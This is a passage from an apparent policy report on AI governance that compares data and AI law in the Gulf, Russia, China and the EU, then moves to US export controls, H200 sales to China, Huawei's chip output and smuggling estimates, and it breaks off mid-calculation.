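The UAE exempts the state more openly than China does. Its 2021 federal data protection law does not cover government data, public authorities that process personal data, or data held by security and judicial bodies. Its 2024 AI charter is voluntary. The Emirati company G42 is on METR's list and so has promised more in public than any Chinese lab, but its chairman is the country's national security adviser, so a government request to break its policy might come from him.

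Saudi Arabia's data law covers public bodies but lets them process personal data without consent for security purposes. The law's regulator, the Saudi Data and AI Authority, also builds AI for the government, including a system that monitors crowds during the Hajj pilgrimage. A resident would have to take a complaint about such a system to the agency that built it.

In Russia, a 2020 law lets companies test AI under relaxed rules, and the industry's code of ethics is voluntary. Until recently, Russians could take cases to the European Court of Human Rights. In 2019, Moscow police used facial recognition to find Nikolay Glukhin, who had travelled on the metro with a life-size cardboard figure of a jailed protester, and a Russian court fined him. The European Court ruled in 2023 that Russia had violated his privacy and his freedom of expression. By then Russia had left the Council of Europe,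 to which the court belongs, and had passed a law against carrying out the court's new judgments.

### Which risks such law can reduce

Chinese law is most effective against crimes that private people commit with AI. People's Daily's *Legal tools essential for AI regulation* reports that a Shanghai court sentenced one app developer to four years in prison and another to 18 months for selling AI-generated obscene content. Both have appealed. The article also reports that police in Jiangsu province detained a man for using AI to spread a false story that two officials had been punished for misconduct. A democracy might also let the officials sue over such a story. But where the police decide what is false and no independent court reviews their decisions, they can easily use a law against AI-generated lies to punish criticism.

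The law can also address accidents at AI companies. A model that escaped its developer's control would threaten the Chinese Communist Party as well as everyone else, so the government has its own reasons to prevent that. Its rules for AI agents and its plan to make companies disclose incidents could make Chinese AI safer. Foreign governments have little reason to doubt the motive for these measures, but more reason to doubt how well they will be carried out. Anthropic has proposed independent monitors inside AI companies in the United States. China has not proposed this and relies on developers' duties, state-backed standards and outside testing. If a company and its regulator both wanted to hide a serious incident, a Chinese journalist could not safely report it.

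The law can do little about abuse by the state, or about many of the accidents in systems that the state runs. A company that offers a chatbot to the public must pass a security assessment, but police who use the same model internally do not have to pass it. If the model wrongly marks someone as a threat, the police can decline to tell them on the grounds that doing so would impede police work. The person then can't appeal because they don't know about the error, even if the police never meant to target them. A comprehensive AI law would change this only if it bound the security services and let someone outside the government enforce it, and Wang did not promise either of these provisions.

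## How far does the law of democracies reach beyond their borders?

A democracy can influence an AI developer outside its territory in two ways. It can set conditions for doing business in its own market, as the European Union does with its AI Act. It can also cut the developer off from goods, software and expertise, as the United States does with export controls. Conditions on market access affect only developers that want customers in that market, while export controls can hurt even a developer that sells nothing abroad, if it needs something the controls cover.

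### What the EU AI Act covers

The EU's AI Act, in force since 2024, places duties mainly on providers, which develop AI systems and market them under their own names, and on deployers, which use those systems in their work. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 2*, it covers any provider that supplies a system or a general-purpose model in the EU, wherever the provider is based. It also covers deployers in the EU, and providers and deployers elsewhere if someone uses their system's output in the EU. A company in Bangalore that uses AI to rank job applicants for an employer in Dublin therefore falls under the Act, even if the software runs only in India.

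The Act exempts AI only if it serves exclusively military, defence or national security purposes, so a face recognition system that a secret service shares with the ordinary police is still covered. But *The AI Act National Security Exception*, a post on the legal site Verfassungsblog, warns that the Act does not deal properly with the overlap between national security and public security.

Since 2 August 2026 the European Commission's AI Office has been able to demand documents from providers of general-purpose models, test the models, order changes and impose fines. Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026) reports that providers of the most advanced models must address risks including cyber attacks, loss of control and threats to fundamental rights. Later that month the Office sent its first formal requests for information to developers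 of some of the most advanced models and to more than 30 companies that had not published a summary of their training data, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*.

The AI Office still depends on what developers tell it. The Act presumes that a model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations, but Ansari's *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) points out that no jurisdiction has an independent technical way to check the figures developers report.

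Collecting a fine abroad can be difficult too. Clearview AI, a US company, scraped billions of photos from the internet to build a face search engine. Between 2022 and 2024, data protection authorities in Italy, Greece, France and the Netherlands fined it a total of about €90 million under EU privacy law. Clearview has no office in the EU and argued that the law did not apply to it. The Dutch authority said that earlier fines had not changed the company's conduct and that it would look into holding the directors personally responsible. A regulator can also try to shut a company out of its market, as Italy did with DeepSeek's chatbot in January 2025, but that does not protect people in other countries.

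### Banned in the EU but legal to export

The EU's AI Act bans some uses of AI outright, including social scoring, scraping faces from the internet to build recognition databases, and using people's faces or other biometric data to infer their race or political opinions. However, AlgorithmWatch, a group that studies automated decision-making, notes that the bans apply only to systems placed on the EU market or used in the EU. Under the Act, a company in Lyon may develop software that sorts faces by ethnic group and sell it to a police force in Central Asia, provided nobody uses the results in the EU.

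Legislators knew about this gap. During the negotiations, Amnesty International objected in *Lawmakers reluctant to stop EU companies profiting from surveillance and abuse* that legislators were ready to allow exports of the technologies they were trying to ban at home. In July 2026 the EU amended the Act and added bans on AI that produces child sexual abuse material or sexual images of people without their consent. *AI Omnibus analysis* (2026), by the digital rights network EDRi, points out that the amendment left the export gap open. The company in Lyon might still need a licence under the EU's separate controls on surveillance exports.

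### When foreign companies follow EU rules everywhere

EU law could still protect people elsewhere if companies found it easier to follow it worldwide than only in the EU. The legal scholar Anu Bradford called this the Brussels effect. In *The Brussels Effect and Artificial Intelligence*, Siegmann and Anderljung (2022) distinguish a de facto effect, in which companies voluntarily apply EU rules outside the EU, from a de jure effect, in which other governments copy those rules.

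Bradford's theory has five conditions, as *Will the EU AI Act Shape Global Regulation* explains. The market must be too large for companies to give up, the regulator must be able to enforce its rules, and the rules must be stricter than those elsewhere. The rules must also govern something that cannot easily move away, such as consumers. Finally, it must be cheaper or easier for a company to make one product for the whole world than to make a separate one for Europe.

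AI meets the last condition only in part. A developer that trains one model for all its customers cannot document the training data for Europeans alone, and a safety test of that model provides some information that applies wherever it is used. But the developer can easily switch labels, refusals and whole features on or off by country. EU rules on training and testing are therefore more likely to spread than EU limits on use. Brookings' *The EU AI Act will have global impact* also predicts a clear effect on AI built into regulated products, although international standards bodies and foreign governments will influence the result.

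The best figures on the de facto effect come from a Thomson Reuters Foundation study of 2,973 companies. Hajdari (2026), in *How the EU AI Act is reshaping company rules*, reports that 13% of them had a formal AI governance framework, 53% of those cited the Act, and 47% of the companies citing it had their headquarters outside the EU. That is about 96 non-EU companies, or 3% of the sample. Many of them probably sell in the EU and so must obey the Act there anyway. Citing the Act in a disclosure also does not show that a company applies it to customers outside the EU. The foundation says the effect "is not yet broad-based".

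Some developers have kept products out of Europe instead. Tencent (2025), the Chinese internet company, excludes the EU, the United Kingdom and South Korea from the licence for its Hunyuan Image 3.0 model. Meta's *Llama 4 Community License Agreement* does not give people and companies based in the EU the rights to its multimodal models, which handle images as well as text. The research group GovAI collected 375 model releases by Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic for *Delays to Frontier AI in the EU and UK* and found that the companies sometimes released models late or not at all in these markets.

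Developers can also sign a voluntary code that helps them show they comply with the Act. The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) lists Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and France's Mistral among the signatories, but not Meta or any major Chinese developer. A company that sells in the EU must obey the Act whether or not it signs the code. Still, the list suggests that the Act has the least influence on the developers of most concern here.

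Few governments have copied the Act either, according to CEPA's *Burying the Brussels Effect*. One explanation it gives is that the Act combines product safety audits, tests for fundamental rights and voluntary codes in a single law that even EU lawyers find hard to follow.

A state security service has almost no reason to adopt EU rules. It has no European sales to lose, and a ban on tracking dissidents would stop it from doing its job. Its suppliers can sell cameras without ethnic profiling software in Europe and with it at home. EU governments have also exempted their own security services, which makes it harder for them to present the Act as a model for other countries' services.

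### How the United States cuts off supply

American export controls apply whether or not the target wants to do business in the United States. A committee from the Commerce, State, Defense and Energy Departments, sometimes joined by the Treasury, decides which organisations go on the Entity List. To list an organisation, it needs reasonable cause, based on specific facts, to believe that the organisation is acting or may act against US national security or foreign policy interests. The committee can add organisations by majority vote but can remove them only by unanimous vote. An organisation gets no hearing before it is listed, though it can petition for removal afterwards.

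American export law covers American goods wherever they are, and foreign goods if controlled American parts make up more than a set share of their value, usually 25%. A German reseller therefore needs a licence to send these goods to a listed organisation, just as an American manufacturer does, and the US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) refuses many applications.

The share of American parts is a poor test for chips, because a Taiwanese factory can use American machines and design software to make a processor that contains no American parts. The foreign direct product rule extends US export controls to some goods made abroad with US technology. In 2020 BIS used a version of it to stop Huawei from buying chips made this way. TSMC, the Taiwanese company that made Huawei's best processors, stopped supplying them that September. Huawei's revenue fell by 29% in 2021, although part of the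 drop came from selling its Honor phone brand.

Nvidia's H200 shows how the current rule for AI chips works. Nvidia designs the chip in California and TSMC makes it in Taiwan. Suppose that a Taiwanese company wants to sell finished H200s to an internet company in Shanghai. The buyer and the seller are both outside the United States, and so are the chips. BIS's rule still requires a licence if the answer to each of these questions is yes:

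1. Did the manufacturer use certain American technology or software, or equipment derived from it? TSMC does, and so do practically all factories that can make such a chip.
2. Is the chip powerful enough to be controlled? The H200 is well above the performance thresholds.
3. Is the chip going to a restricted destination, or to a company whose headquarters or ultimate parent is in a country under a US arms embargo? Shanghai qualifies, and so would the buyer's subsidiary in Singapore.

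The Taiwanese seller therefore has to apply to Washington. It generally wouldn't have to apply to sell the same chip to a French company that has no such parent.

In January 2026 BIS agreed to consider sales of H200 chips to China case by case, under conditions described in *A Changing Export Control Landscape* (Tang and Tran, 2026). The applicant must certify that the sale will not materially delay American orders and that total shipments to China will stay below half of those to US customers. It must also screen the chips' users. The chips must pass through a testing laboratory in the United States before going to China, so that the US government can collect a 25% tariff.

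Foreign companies obey because they need American machines, software and customers, and because BIS can fine them. In 2023 Seagate, an American-run maker of hard drives with factories in Asia, agreed to pay $300 million for sending Huawei 7.4 million drives without a licence. But the law is much stronger before a sale than after it. Tang and Tran note that buyers can redirect chips inside China or hide the real user behind a shell company. Ansari adds that the controls rely on someone being able to verify how buyers use the chips but provide no way to do it.

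Two other instruments apply regardless of how a foreign factory made its goods. Since October 2022, "US persons" (US citizens, permanent residents and companies, and anyone in the United States) have needed a licence to help certain Chinese factories make advanced chips, even if all the equipment is foreign. ASML, the Dutch maker of lithography machines, promptly told its American staff to stop serving customers in China. But people can change nationality. Gerald Yin, who founded the Chinese toolmaker AMEC, was a US citizen when the rule came out, and AMEC has since listed him as a Chinese citizen.

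BIS can also write to a single company to require a licence for a particular product or destination. In August 2022 it sent Nvidia a letter saying that the company needed a licence to sell its A100 and H100 chips to China or Russia. BIS published a general rule six weeks later. Letters are fast because they need no public consultation, but they bind only the companies that receive them. The June 2026 order on Anthropic's models, which also bound one company, showed how much a hasty instruction can harm users in allied countries.

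### What became of the companies listed over Xinjiang

When the Commerce Department listed organisations over Xinjiang in October 2019, it said all of them were involved in China's campaign of repression, mass arbitrary detention and high-tech surveillance against Uighurs, Kazakhs and other Muslim minorities. Eight of them were companies. Hikvision and Dahua make cameras, and SenseTime, Megvii and Yitu specialised in face recognition. The others were the voice recognition company iFlyTek, the digital forensics company Meiya Pico, and Yixin.

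The public evidence was stronger against some of these companies than others. Hikvision had won surveillance contracts from local governments in Xinjiang, including one to put cameras at the entrances of nearly a thousand mosques. Human Rights Watch had reported that iFlyTek supplied police there with equipment for collecting voice samples. Megvii said that about 1% of its revenue in 2018 had come from Xinjiang and none in the first half of 2019. The official notice did not give the evidence against each company, so outsiders could not judge whether Megvii deserved the same treatment as Hikvision.

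The camera makers and iFlyTek grew despite the listing. Between 2019 and 2024, Hikvision's revenue rose from 57.7 billion yuan to 92.5 billion, Dahua's from about 26 billion to 32 billion, and iFlyTek's from about 10 billion to 23 billion. Hikvision had stocked up on parts and replaced American ones, and an ordinary surveillance camera does not need the most advanced chips. All three companies also had plenty of customers in China, including the state.

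The face recognition specialists did worse, partly because they needed investors. Megvii never completed a planned share sale in Hong Kong and withdrew another in Shanghai in 2024. In 2021 Yitu dropped its plan to list. SenseTime was about to sell shares in December 2021 when the US Treasury barred Americans from investing in it, saying that its software could identify Uighurs. It went ahead three weeks later without American investors and raised about $740 million. SenseTime has made heavy losses since and now earns most of its revenue from generative AI. It is hard to say how much of the three companies' trouble the US caused, since all of them were already losing money and faced strong competition.

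The 2019 listing also did not include a foreign direct product rule, so the companies could still buy many chips made abroad with American tools. In October 2022, BIS applied such a rule to 28 listed organisations, including SenseTime, Megvii and iFlyTek but not Hikvision.

The listing did not require anyone to stop the surveillance in Xinjiang or take down a camera, and the police could keep buying Chinese equipment. In late 2024 Hikvision disclosed that it was ending contracts held by five subsidiaries in the region. The disclosure came more than five years after the listing, and other countries had restricted Hikvision's cameras in the meantime, so the Entity List was at most one reason for ending the contracts.

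Listing a company can work better if it depends on American technology and has a way off the list. In February 2024 the US listed Sandvine, a Canadian network company whose products the Egyptian government had used for censorship and mass monitoring. Sandvine changed its leadership, left 32 countries and began leaving another 24, and the US removed it from the list that October. Hikvision and SenseTime could not have cut ties with the Chinese state so easily.

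### Would strict rules at home create havens?

A developer could respond to strict rules in a democracy by moving to a country with weaker ones. But a company that moves its lab from Paris to Dubai must still comply with the AI Act if it wants to sell its model in Paris. Moving would help more if a law required government approval for each training run, because that law would apply where the company trains the model rather than where it sells it. The companies in GovAI's data withheld or delayed products, which is not evidence that they moved their research. A new data centre in the Gulf does not show that its owner moved to avoid regulation, because cheap power and state money also attract data centres there.

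Belfield argues that a "compute haven", by analogy with a tax haven, would struggle to get chips. The main suppliers are in the United States, Taiwan, the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea. If these countries regulated frontier AI themselves, they would not want a haven to undercut their companies or build an unsafe system that might harm them. A haven could not rely on a stockpile either, since chips go out of date within a few years. To act on the suppliers' shared interest, Belfield proposes an agreement under which countries could import advanced chips only if international inspectors had certified their rules for frontier AI.

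Belfield acknowledges that importers such as the UAE and Saudi Arabia might resent the agreement, and that it would encourage smuggling, domestic chip-making and methods that need less compute. The last two are a particular problem because each would weaken the suppliers' hold over the haven.

The larger problem is that the argument assumes that suppliers have strict rules of their own. The United States, the most important supplier, has no overarching federal AI law, as Hajdari notes, and in January 2025 it revoked the executive order that had made developers report their largest training runs. Chip suppliers could refuse to serve a haven, but the United States currently sells chips without asking how the buyer's country regulates frontier AI. None of the reasons it gave for the UAE's favoured status in 2026 concerned rules for frontier AI. Its terms for selling H200s to China protect American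 supply and bring in tariff revenue, but do not require the buyer to test a model for dangerous abilities.

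## Do chip export controls limit the computing power of restricted countries?

China is the only restricted country with a large AI industry, and export controls have left it with far less computing power than the United States. The Chinese government added to the shortage during 2026 by turning away chips that the United States was willing to sell. China also makes its own AI chips, and critics argue that the controls have pushed it to make more.

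### Where the supply chain is narrowest

In an AI chip, pieces of silicon called logic dies do the arithmetic, and stacks of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) beside them supply the data. Nvidia designs most of the leading chips. TSMC makes Nvidia's logic dies and joins them to the memory in a single package. The memory comes from SK Hynix and Samsung in South Korea and Micron in the United States. TSMC needs extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines, which only ASML sells. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Components* tracks logic dies, packaging and memory as the three critical inputs, and a shortage of any of them delays production of the finished chip.

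China has its own companies at most of these stages. Huawei designs AI chips, SMIC manufactures them and CXMT makes memory. The United States and its allies therefore ban sales to China of lithography machines and memory as well as Nvidia's best chips. The bans on machines and memory limit how many substitutes Huawei can make.

Chipmaking machines are easier to control than chips. Factories produce chips by the million, and smugglers can hide them easily. The machines are heavy and few, and they need specialists to install and maintain them, according to *The Limits of Chip Export Controls in Meeting the China Challenge*, published by the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank.

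### How the United States scores a chip

US rules rate chips by "total processing performance". This is the number of operations a chip can do each second, in trillions, multiplied by the bit length, which is how many binary digits each number in the calculation has. An Nvidia H100 can do 1,979 trillion operations a second on 8-bit numbers:

1,979 × 8 = 15,832

With 16-bit numbers, the H100 does about half as many operations, 989 trillion per second, but its score is almost the same, at 15,824. If the score were not multiplied by bit length, a chip would look twice as powerful because its maker quoted its speed on shorter numbers.

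A data-centre chip that scores 4,800 or more needs a licence for China, as do some weaker chips with high performance for their area. The H100 scores more than three times the threshold. Nvidia designed the H20 for Chinese customers and kept its score under the threshold, at 2,368.

Researchers use almost the same calculation to add up different kinds of chips. They count each chip as a fraction or multiple of an H100 and call the total H100-equivalents. An H20 counts as about 0.15. Huawei's newest AI chip, the Ascend 950, counts as about 0.5, although the H100 went on sale four years earlier.

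The score leaves out memory speed, which matters a great deal when running a finished model, because the chip must read the model's weights from memory again for each piece of the answer. The H20 is far slower than the H100 at arithmetic but reads its memory faster, so it is poor for training and good for running finished models. A limit based on the score therefore restricts training more than use. For a government that wants to run a model over millions of messages, the H20 could be nearly as useful as the chips it cannot buy.

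### Four years of changing rules

In October 2022 the United States barred unlicensed sales to China of chips at least as capable as Nvidia's A100, and restricted the equipment for making them. The rule covered only chips that also exchanged data with other chips above a set speed, so Nvidia made the A800 and H800, which had slower connections but kept most of the computing power of the A100 and H100. In October 2023 the US Bureau of Industry and Security restricted these chips too. It also extended the licence requirement to countries in the Middle East and to foreign offices of companies with headquarters in China. In December 2024 it added high-bandwidth memory to the controls.

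The Biden administration went furthest in January 2025 with its "diffusion rule". The rule divided the world into allies that could buy freely, countries of concern that could buy almost nothing, and a large middle group that faced quotas and paperwork, according to Brookings' *Ball game's over* (2026). Critics warned that the middle group would eventually turn to Chinese chips. In May, days before the rule was due to take effect, the Trump administration said it would not enforce it. The administration did not formally rescind and replace the rule until November 2026, according to Business Standard's *How China got access to Nvidia's AI chips*. In the meantime, data centres in places such as Singapore could buy advanced chips without a licence and rent them to Chinese companies.

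Nvidia had legally sold hundreds of thousands of H20 chips to China when DeepSeek's success in January 2025 set off a rush for more. In April the US government banned the chip, and Nvidia wrote off $5.5 billion. In July the government reversed the ban. By the time President Trump called the H20 "obsolete", Chinese officials were telling companies not to buy it, citing security concerns, and Nvidia stopped making it.

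In December 2025 Trump agreed to let Nvidia sell China the H200, which has over six times the H20's processing power. McGuire, a former US official now at the Council on Foreign Relations, wrote in *China's AI Chip Deficit* that it was the most powerful AI chip the United States had ever approved for China. Supporters hoped that Chinese developers would stay dependent on Nvidia and buy less from Huawei. But the H200 contains a type of memory that the United States does not let companies sell to China separately. McGuire calculated that three million H200s would give China more computing power in 2026 than it could produce domestically in any year until 2028 or 2029.

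### Chips approved and chips delivered

Between December 2025 and May 2026, companies sought permission to ship 3.4 million Nvidia H200s and AMD MI325Xs to China, and the Commerce Department approved 879,000, according to House Foreign Affairs Committee figures in Outlook India's *US Approved 879,000 AI Chips To China*. An H200 computes about as fast as an H100, so the approved chips would provide at least as much computing power as all the chips Epoch AI expects Huawei to produce in 2026.

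Nextgov's *Lawmakers worry over new rule* (2026) reports that the official in charge of the policy told Congress the department would approve no chips for a military end user. Yet Tencent, Alibaba, Baidu and the carmaker BYD received 31% of the approvals, and all four are on a Pentagon list of companies with alleged ties to China's military. Two US departments were therefore treating the same buyers very differently, although being on the list does not prove that a company would use these chips for the military.

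Few of the approved chips arrived. By mid-May Nvidia had sold none, and in July a Commerce official told Congress there had been "very few" shipments, according to the South China Morning Post. Some later reached ByteDance and Tencent. Tom's Hardware's *First Nvidia H200 shipments reach China* reports that most licensed chips had to stay in Hong Kong, which lacks the electricity to run them.

By November, several large Chinese internet companies had each received about 10,000 H200 chips, while about 600,000 were in Hong Kong, still awaiting Beijing's permission to enter the mainland, according to unnamed sources in CNA's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval*. The size of the stockpile is uncertain. Nvidia reported $2.4 billion in licensed sales to China for the quarter that ended in October. Forkast puts the price for Chinese orders at about $27,000 a chip,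 so those sales would cover fewer than 90,000 chips. Either most of the chips in Hong Kong did not yet count as sold, or the sources overstated the number.

Nvidia then stopped all licensed shipments. CBS News' *Nvidia says it will stop selling some AI data center chips* reports that the company's interim chief executive, Colette Kress, announced the decision in November without giving a reason.

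### Why Beijing refused

Chinese companies wanted H200 chips, but their government held back. The companies ordered more than two million after the United States opened sales, and by late October a server with eight of them cost over 6 million yuan (about $900,000) in mainland China, three times the price a year earlier.

Brookings compares the policy to China's treatment of Visa and Mastercard. For years Beijing kept both out of domestic payments, and merchants put up with worse service while China's own card network improved. Officials may accept weaker AI models today for the same reason. They also learned from the H20 episode that Washington could approve a chip, watch Chinese companies build on it, and then ban it. Brookings adds that Beijing may care more about spreading good AI through the economy than about having the best model.

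McGuire suggested a different motive in December 2025. He argued that China was so short of computing power that it was almost certainly refusing the H20 to bargain for better chips. Beijing was then offered better chips but still held most of them at the border, which makes bargaining a less likely explanation. In July 2026 officials reportedly told companies that they could buy limited numbers of H200s for training, probably fewer than 200,000 in total, and should use Chinese chips to run their models. This looks much more like industrial policy, with Beijing letting in foreign chips where Huawei's were weakest and saving the rest of the market for domestic suppliers.

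The export controls are therefore only partly responsible for the 2026 shortage. US rules kept out Nvidia's best chips, but it was mainly Beijing that kept out the H200. If Beijing allowed the H200 in while Washington's licences remained in force, China could gain a great deal of computing power within months.

### How much computing power China has

Epoch AI estimated national shares since 2022, about 10% for China and 72% for the United States, by combining customs records from around the world with estimates of what each country makes for itself. An earlier study, *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025), got a similar result with a different method. It collected public data on more than 500 large AI computer systems and found about 75% of the computing power in the United States and 15% in China. Both methods count chips by location, so China's share leaves out the chips that Chinese companies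 rent abroad.

These shares do not show what China would have had without controls. McGuire reports that China provided 20 to 25% of Nvidia's revenue before 2022. If it had kept a similar share of the world's AI chips, it would have at least twice its present share. The comparison is rough, because Nvidia's revenue then included many products unrelated to AI. McGuire also reports that American cloud companies invest seven times as much in AI data centres as their Chinese competitors, and attributes the gap to the shortage of chips. But Chinese AI firms also earn much less from their products, and some might have built less even with free access to Nvidia's chips.

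The evidence on production is stronger. Epoch AI expects Huawei to make 1.5 million AI chips in 2026 and Nvidia 5.9 million. Because Nvidia's chips are much more powerful, that equals 880,000 H100-equivalents for Huawei and 23 million for Nvidia, so Huawei would produce less than 4% as much computing power. Even using Epoch AI's highest estimate for Huawei and its lowest for Nvidia, the share would be only 6%.

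To estimate Huawei's output, Epoch AI worked out how much memory the company could get from each source and how many chips that memory would support:

| Huawei chip | Units in 2026 | Source of memory |
|---|---|---|
| Ascend 950PR | 750,000 | Slower memory, probably made in China |
| Ascend 910C | 430,000 | Foreign HBM, stockpiled or smuggled |
| Ascend 950DT | 240,000 | Chinese HBM |
| Ascend 950DT | 80,000 | Smuggled HBM |

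Only the 240,000 chips in the third row use high-bandwidth memory (HBM) made in China. Chinese firms bought more than 10 million stacks of foreign HBM before the memory controls took effect, and Epoch AI expects them to run out in 2026. Many of the logic dies in the 910C came from TSMC, which made them for Huawei's shell companies without knowing they were for Huawei. Huawei's current output is therefore higher than China could achieve alone. The smuggling figures are the least certain part of the table because they are based on unusual jumps in the revenue of two memory distributors.

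Earlier forecasts underestimated how many chips Huawei could make. In 2025 the US Commerce Department put that year's output at 200,000. McGuire used a central estimate of 400,000 and a deliberately aggressive one of 800,000. Epoch AI now thinks Huawei did make about 800,000. But even in McGuire's aggressive scenario, Huawei's chips would provide only 5% as much computing power as Nvidia's in 2025 and 4% in 2026, so the underestimate barely affects the conclusion that Huawei is far behind Nvidia.

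In practice, Huawei's chips probably do worse than these figures suggest, because its software is less mature than Nvidia's. DeepSeek's researchers found that the 910C performed 60% as well as an H100. DeepSeek later tried to train its R2 model on Huawei chips but could not complete a training run, even with help from Huawei's engineers, and went back to Nvidia chips.

Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) puts the capacity of Huawei's data centre at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, at 81,000 H100-equivalents in August 2026. That is 7% of the capacity of Colossus 2, SpaceX's data centre in Tennessee and the largest in the world. Horinger should grow to about 141,000 H100-equivalents by early 2028. Epoch AI's analysts followed the site's construction in satellite images and treated a building as operational once it was structurally complete and the fans on its cooling towers were turning. They estimated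 the number of chips from the cooling equipment, company statements and a reported figure for how full the racks were. Horinger is only one site, but the size of the biggest sites matters as well as the national total, because frontier training needs so many linked chips.

Export controls do not limit the computing power of countries that the US government favours, whatever their record on human rights. McGuire calculated that the 35,000 advanced Nvidia chips the United States planned to sell to the UAE in 2025 had half the processing power of all the AI chips Huawei would make in China that year.

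### Do controls speed up self-sufficiency?

The most serious objection to chip controls is that they may strengthen the Chinese chip industry they are meant to hold back. CSIS's *China’s Localization Drive in Semiconductors Gains Impetus from Allied Chip Export Controls* argues that the Chinese government pressed companies for decades to buy Chinese chips and machines, but the results were disappointing because foreign products were better. The controls gave those companies a reason of their own to switch. A factory that might lose its American supplier next year has to find a Chinese one now, and the Chinese supplier gains revenue and a demanding customer.

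Sales figures fit this argument. Before the controls, Chinese firms supplied 10 to 15% of the chipmaking equipment sold in China. Their share rose to 25% in 2024 and 35% in 2025. The research firm TrendForce expects Chinese companies to have half of the country's AI chip market in 2026. Huawei had seemed finished after the United States cut off its supplies, but in 2023 it released a phone with an advanced processor made by SMIC.

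Supporters of the controls reply that China began its drive to build a domestic chip industry in 2014, eight years before the main restrictions. An Asia Society article argues that this ambition predates the controls, which forced Chinese companies to use inferior products at a critical time. SMIC's most advanced process reportedly costs 40 to 50% more than TSMC's equivalent and yields only about a third as many working chips. IFP, a Washington think tank, adds that Beijing would find customers for Huawei whether or not Nvidia could sell in China. Beijing's actions since then support that point. In 2025 it banned purchases of the H20 and another downgraded Nvidia chip, and in 2026 it held back the H200.

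The two sides disagree partly because they measure different things. CSIS looks mainly at market share, which rises when foreign sellers leave, even if domestic output hardly changes. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer* found that Huawei had, on paper, overtaken Nvidia as China's leading source of AI computing power, and attributed this to the pause in Nvidia's exports. CSIS acknowledges that Chinese equipment makers' gains probably came from machines for making older kinds of chip. Still, the timing is hard to dismiss, because although China had been spending heavily since 2014, its equipment makers' share stayed low until about 2021 and rose quickly after the controls.

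The ban on Nvidia's chips probably helps Huawei, while the bans on lithography machines and memory hold it back. The Nvidia ban sends customers to Huawei, and Epoch AI thinks this could improve Huawei's software, because developers who have no alternative will find its faults and help to fix them. The other bans limit how many chips Huawei can make for those customers. So far, they have had a much larger effect than the Nvidia ban.

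### What holds Chinese production back

Memory is the tightest constraint today. Epoch AI compares Nvidia with a hypothetical Huawei that uses only Chinese high-bandwidth memory. Nvidia has more usable memory and gets more computing power from each gigabyte, and multiplying these two advantages gives its total lead in computing power.

- In 2026: 73 × 2.7 ≈ 200
- In 2028: 11 × 9 ≈ 100

Chinese memory production should grow fast enough to remove most of Huawei's memory shortage. But Nvidia's chips are improving faster than Huawei's, so the performance gap is widening, and Nvidia would still produce about 100 times as much computing power as Huawei in 2028. Smuggling would not narrow this gap by much. Even if Huawei smuggled in ten times as much memory as Chinese firms supplied, an implausible amount worth over $40 billion, it would reach only about 11% of Nvidia's output that year.

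Huawei's chips improve slowly because their manufacturer, SMIC, has no EUV lithography machines. It has to print each fine layer in several passes with older equipment, which is slower and causes more defects. SMIC's best process in mass production fits 113 million transistors on a square millimetre, about half as many as the TSMC process used for Nvidia's newest chips. Scientists in Shenzhen, working with former ASML engineers, have reportedly built a prototype EUV machine using parts from old ASML machines, but Epoch AI does not expect China to be using its own EUV machines until after 2030.

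Huawei's plan for getting round this is to stack two layers of logic on top of each other, a method it calls LogicFolding. It hopes to match the density of TSMC's future 1.4-nanometre process by 2031. The difficulty is that defects multiply with size. If they fall at random, the share of dies without one is

yield = e^(−defects per mm² × area in mm²)

Suppose 70% of Huawei's 137 mm² phone dies work. At the same defect rate, only 12% of 800 mm² dies, roughly the largest a factory can print, would work. A stack needs two working dies, so about half of the phone stacks would work but only about 1% of the large ones. Huawei is therefore starting with phones and does not plan to use this stacking method in its AI chips until 2030. Nvidia expects to stack denser layers in 2028.

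The export controls don't cover most of the machines that bond these layers together. Besi, the leading maker of one type, earned 27% of its revenue in China in the first half of 2025 and 45% in the last quarter. This is an obvious gap for governments that want the controls to keep working into the 2030s.

Epoch AI calculates that, under optimistic assumptions about Chinese memory, Huawei could make 12 to 18 million H100-equivalents in 2030. That would be less than a fifth of what it expects Nvidia to make in 2028, but more than half of what Nvidia is making in 2026. The comparison with 2028 is reassuring if the goal is to keep democracies ahead, but the comparison with 2026 matters more if the concern is what a government could do with today's best AI. By that measure, the controls delay China by only several years.

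### What the controls cost suppliers

The controls have cost Nvidia billions of dollars. Besides the $5.5 billion write-off, its H20 sales fell by $4 billion in one quarter of 2025, according to Geopolitechs' *Huawei Executive*. But demand elsewhere has grown so quickly that the company hardly needs China. Its revenue in the quarter to October 2026 was $115.8 billion, twice as much as a year earlier, and only about 2% of that came from the licensed Chinese sales it was about to give up. Because memory is scarce and American customers are waiting, Nvidia can sell most of what it makes to other buyers. That would change if demand for AI chips fell.

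Makers of chipmaking equipment may have more to lose, since a Chinese factory that has redesigned its production around Chinese tools has little reason to switch back. American toolmakers told CSIS in 2025 that their sales to China were often still rising, but much more slowly than they would have been without this switching. CSIS warns that lost sales also leave them with less money for research and less knowledge of what Chinese firms are doing. The toolmakers would gain from looser controls, so they may be overstating the effect, but their Chinese rivals' growing market share supports the general complaint.

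## How much computing power gets through by smuggling and rental?

Besides buying licensed chips and making its own, China gets AI computing power by smuggling in restricted chips and renting chips that stay abroad. In October 2026 the Institute for Progress estimated that smuggled chips provided about 22% of China's AI computing power that year and rented chips about 24%, according to Mint. If that is right, nearly half of that computing power comes from chips that American companies could not have sold to China without a licence. Smuggling breaks US law, but until November 2026 most renting did not.

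### Counting smuggled chips

Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimated chip smuggling into China in two ways. It counted chips leaving the legitimate supply chain, for example when a front company in Southeast Asia orders servers and sends them on to China, and it counted chips sold by brokers in China. Every smuggled chip has to pass through both stages, so the two counts should give roughly the same total.

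To count diverted chips, Epoch AI added up the allegations in indictments and press investigations from 2024 and 2025. They came to about 157,000 chips, or almost 300,000 H100-equivalents. Investigators miss some smuggling, so Epoch AI divided by the share it thinks they detect, which could be anything from 10% to 80%:

- If they detect 80%: 300,000 ÷ 0.8 = 375,000
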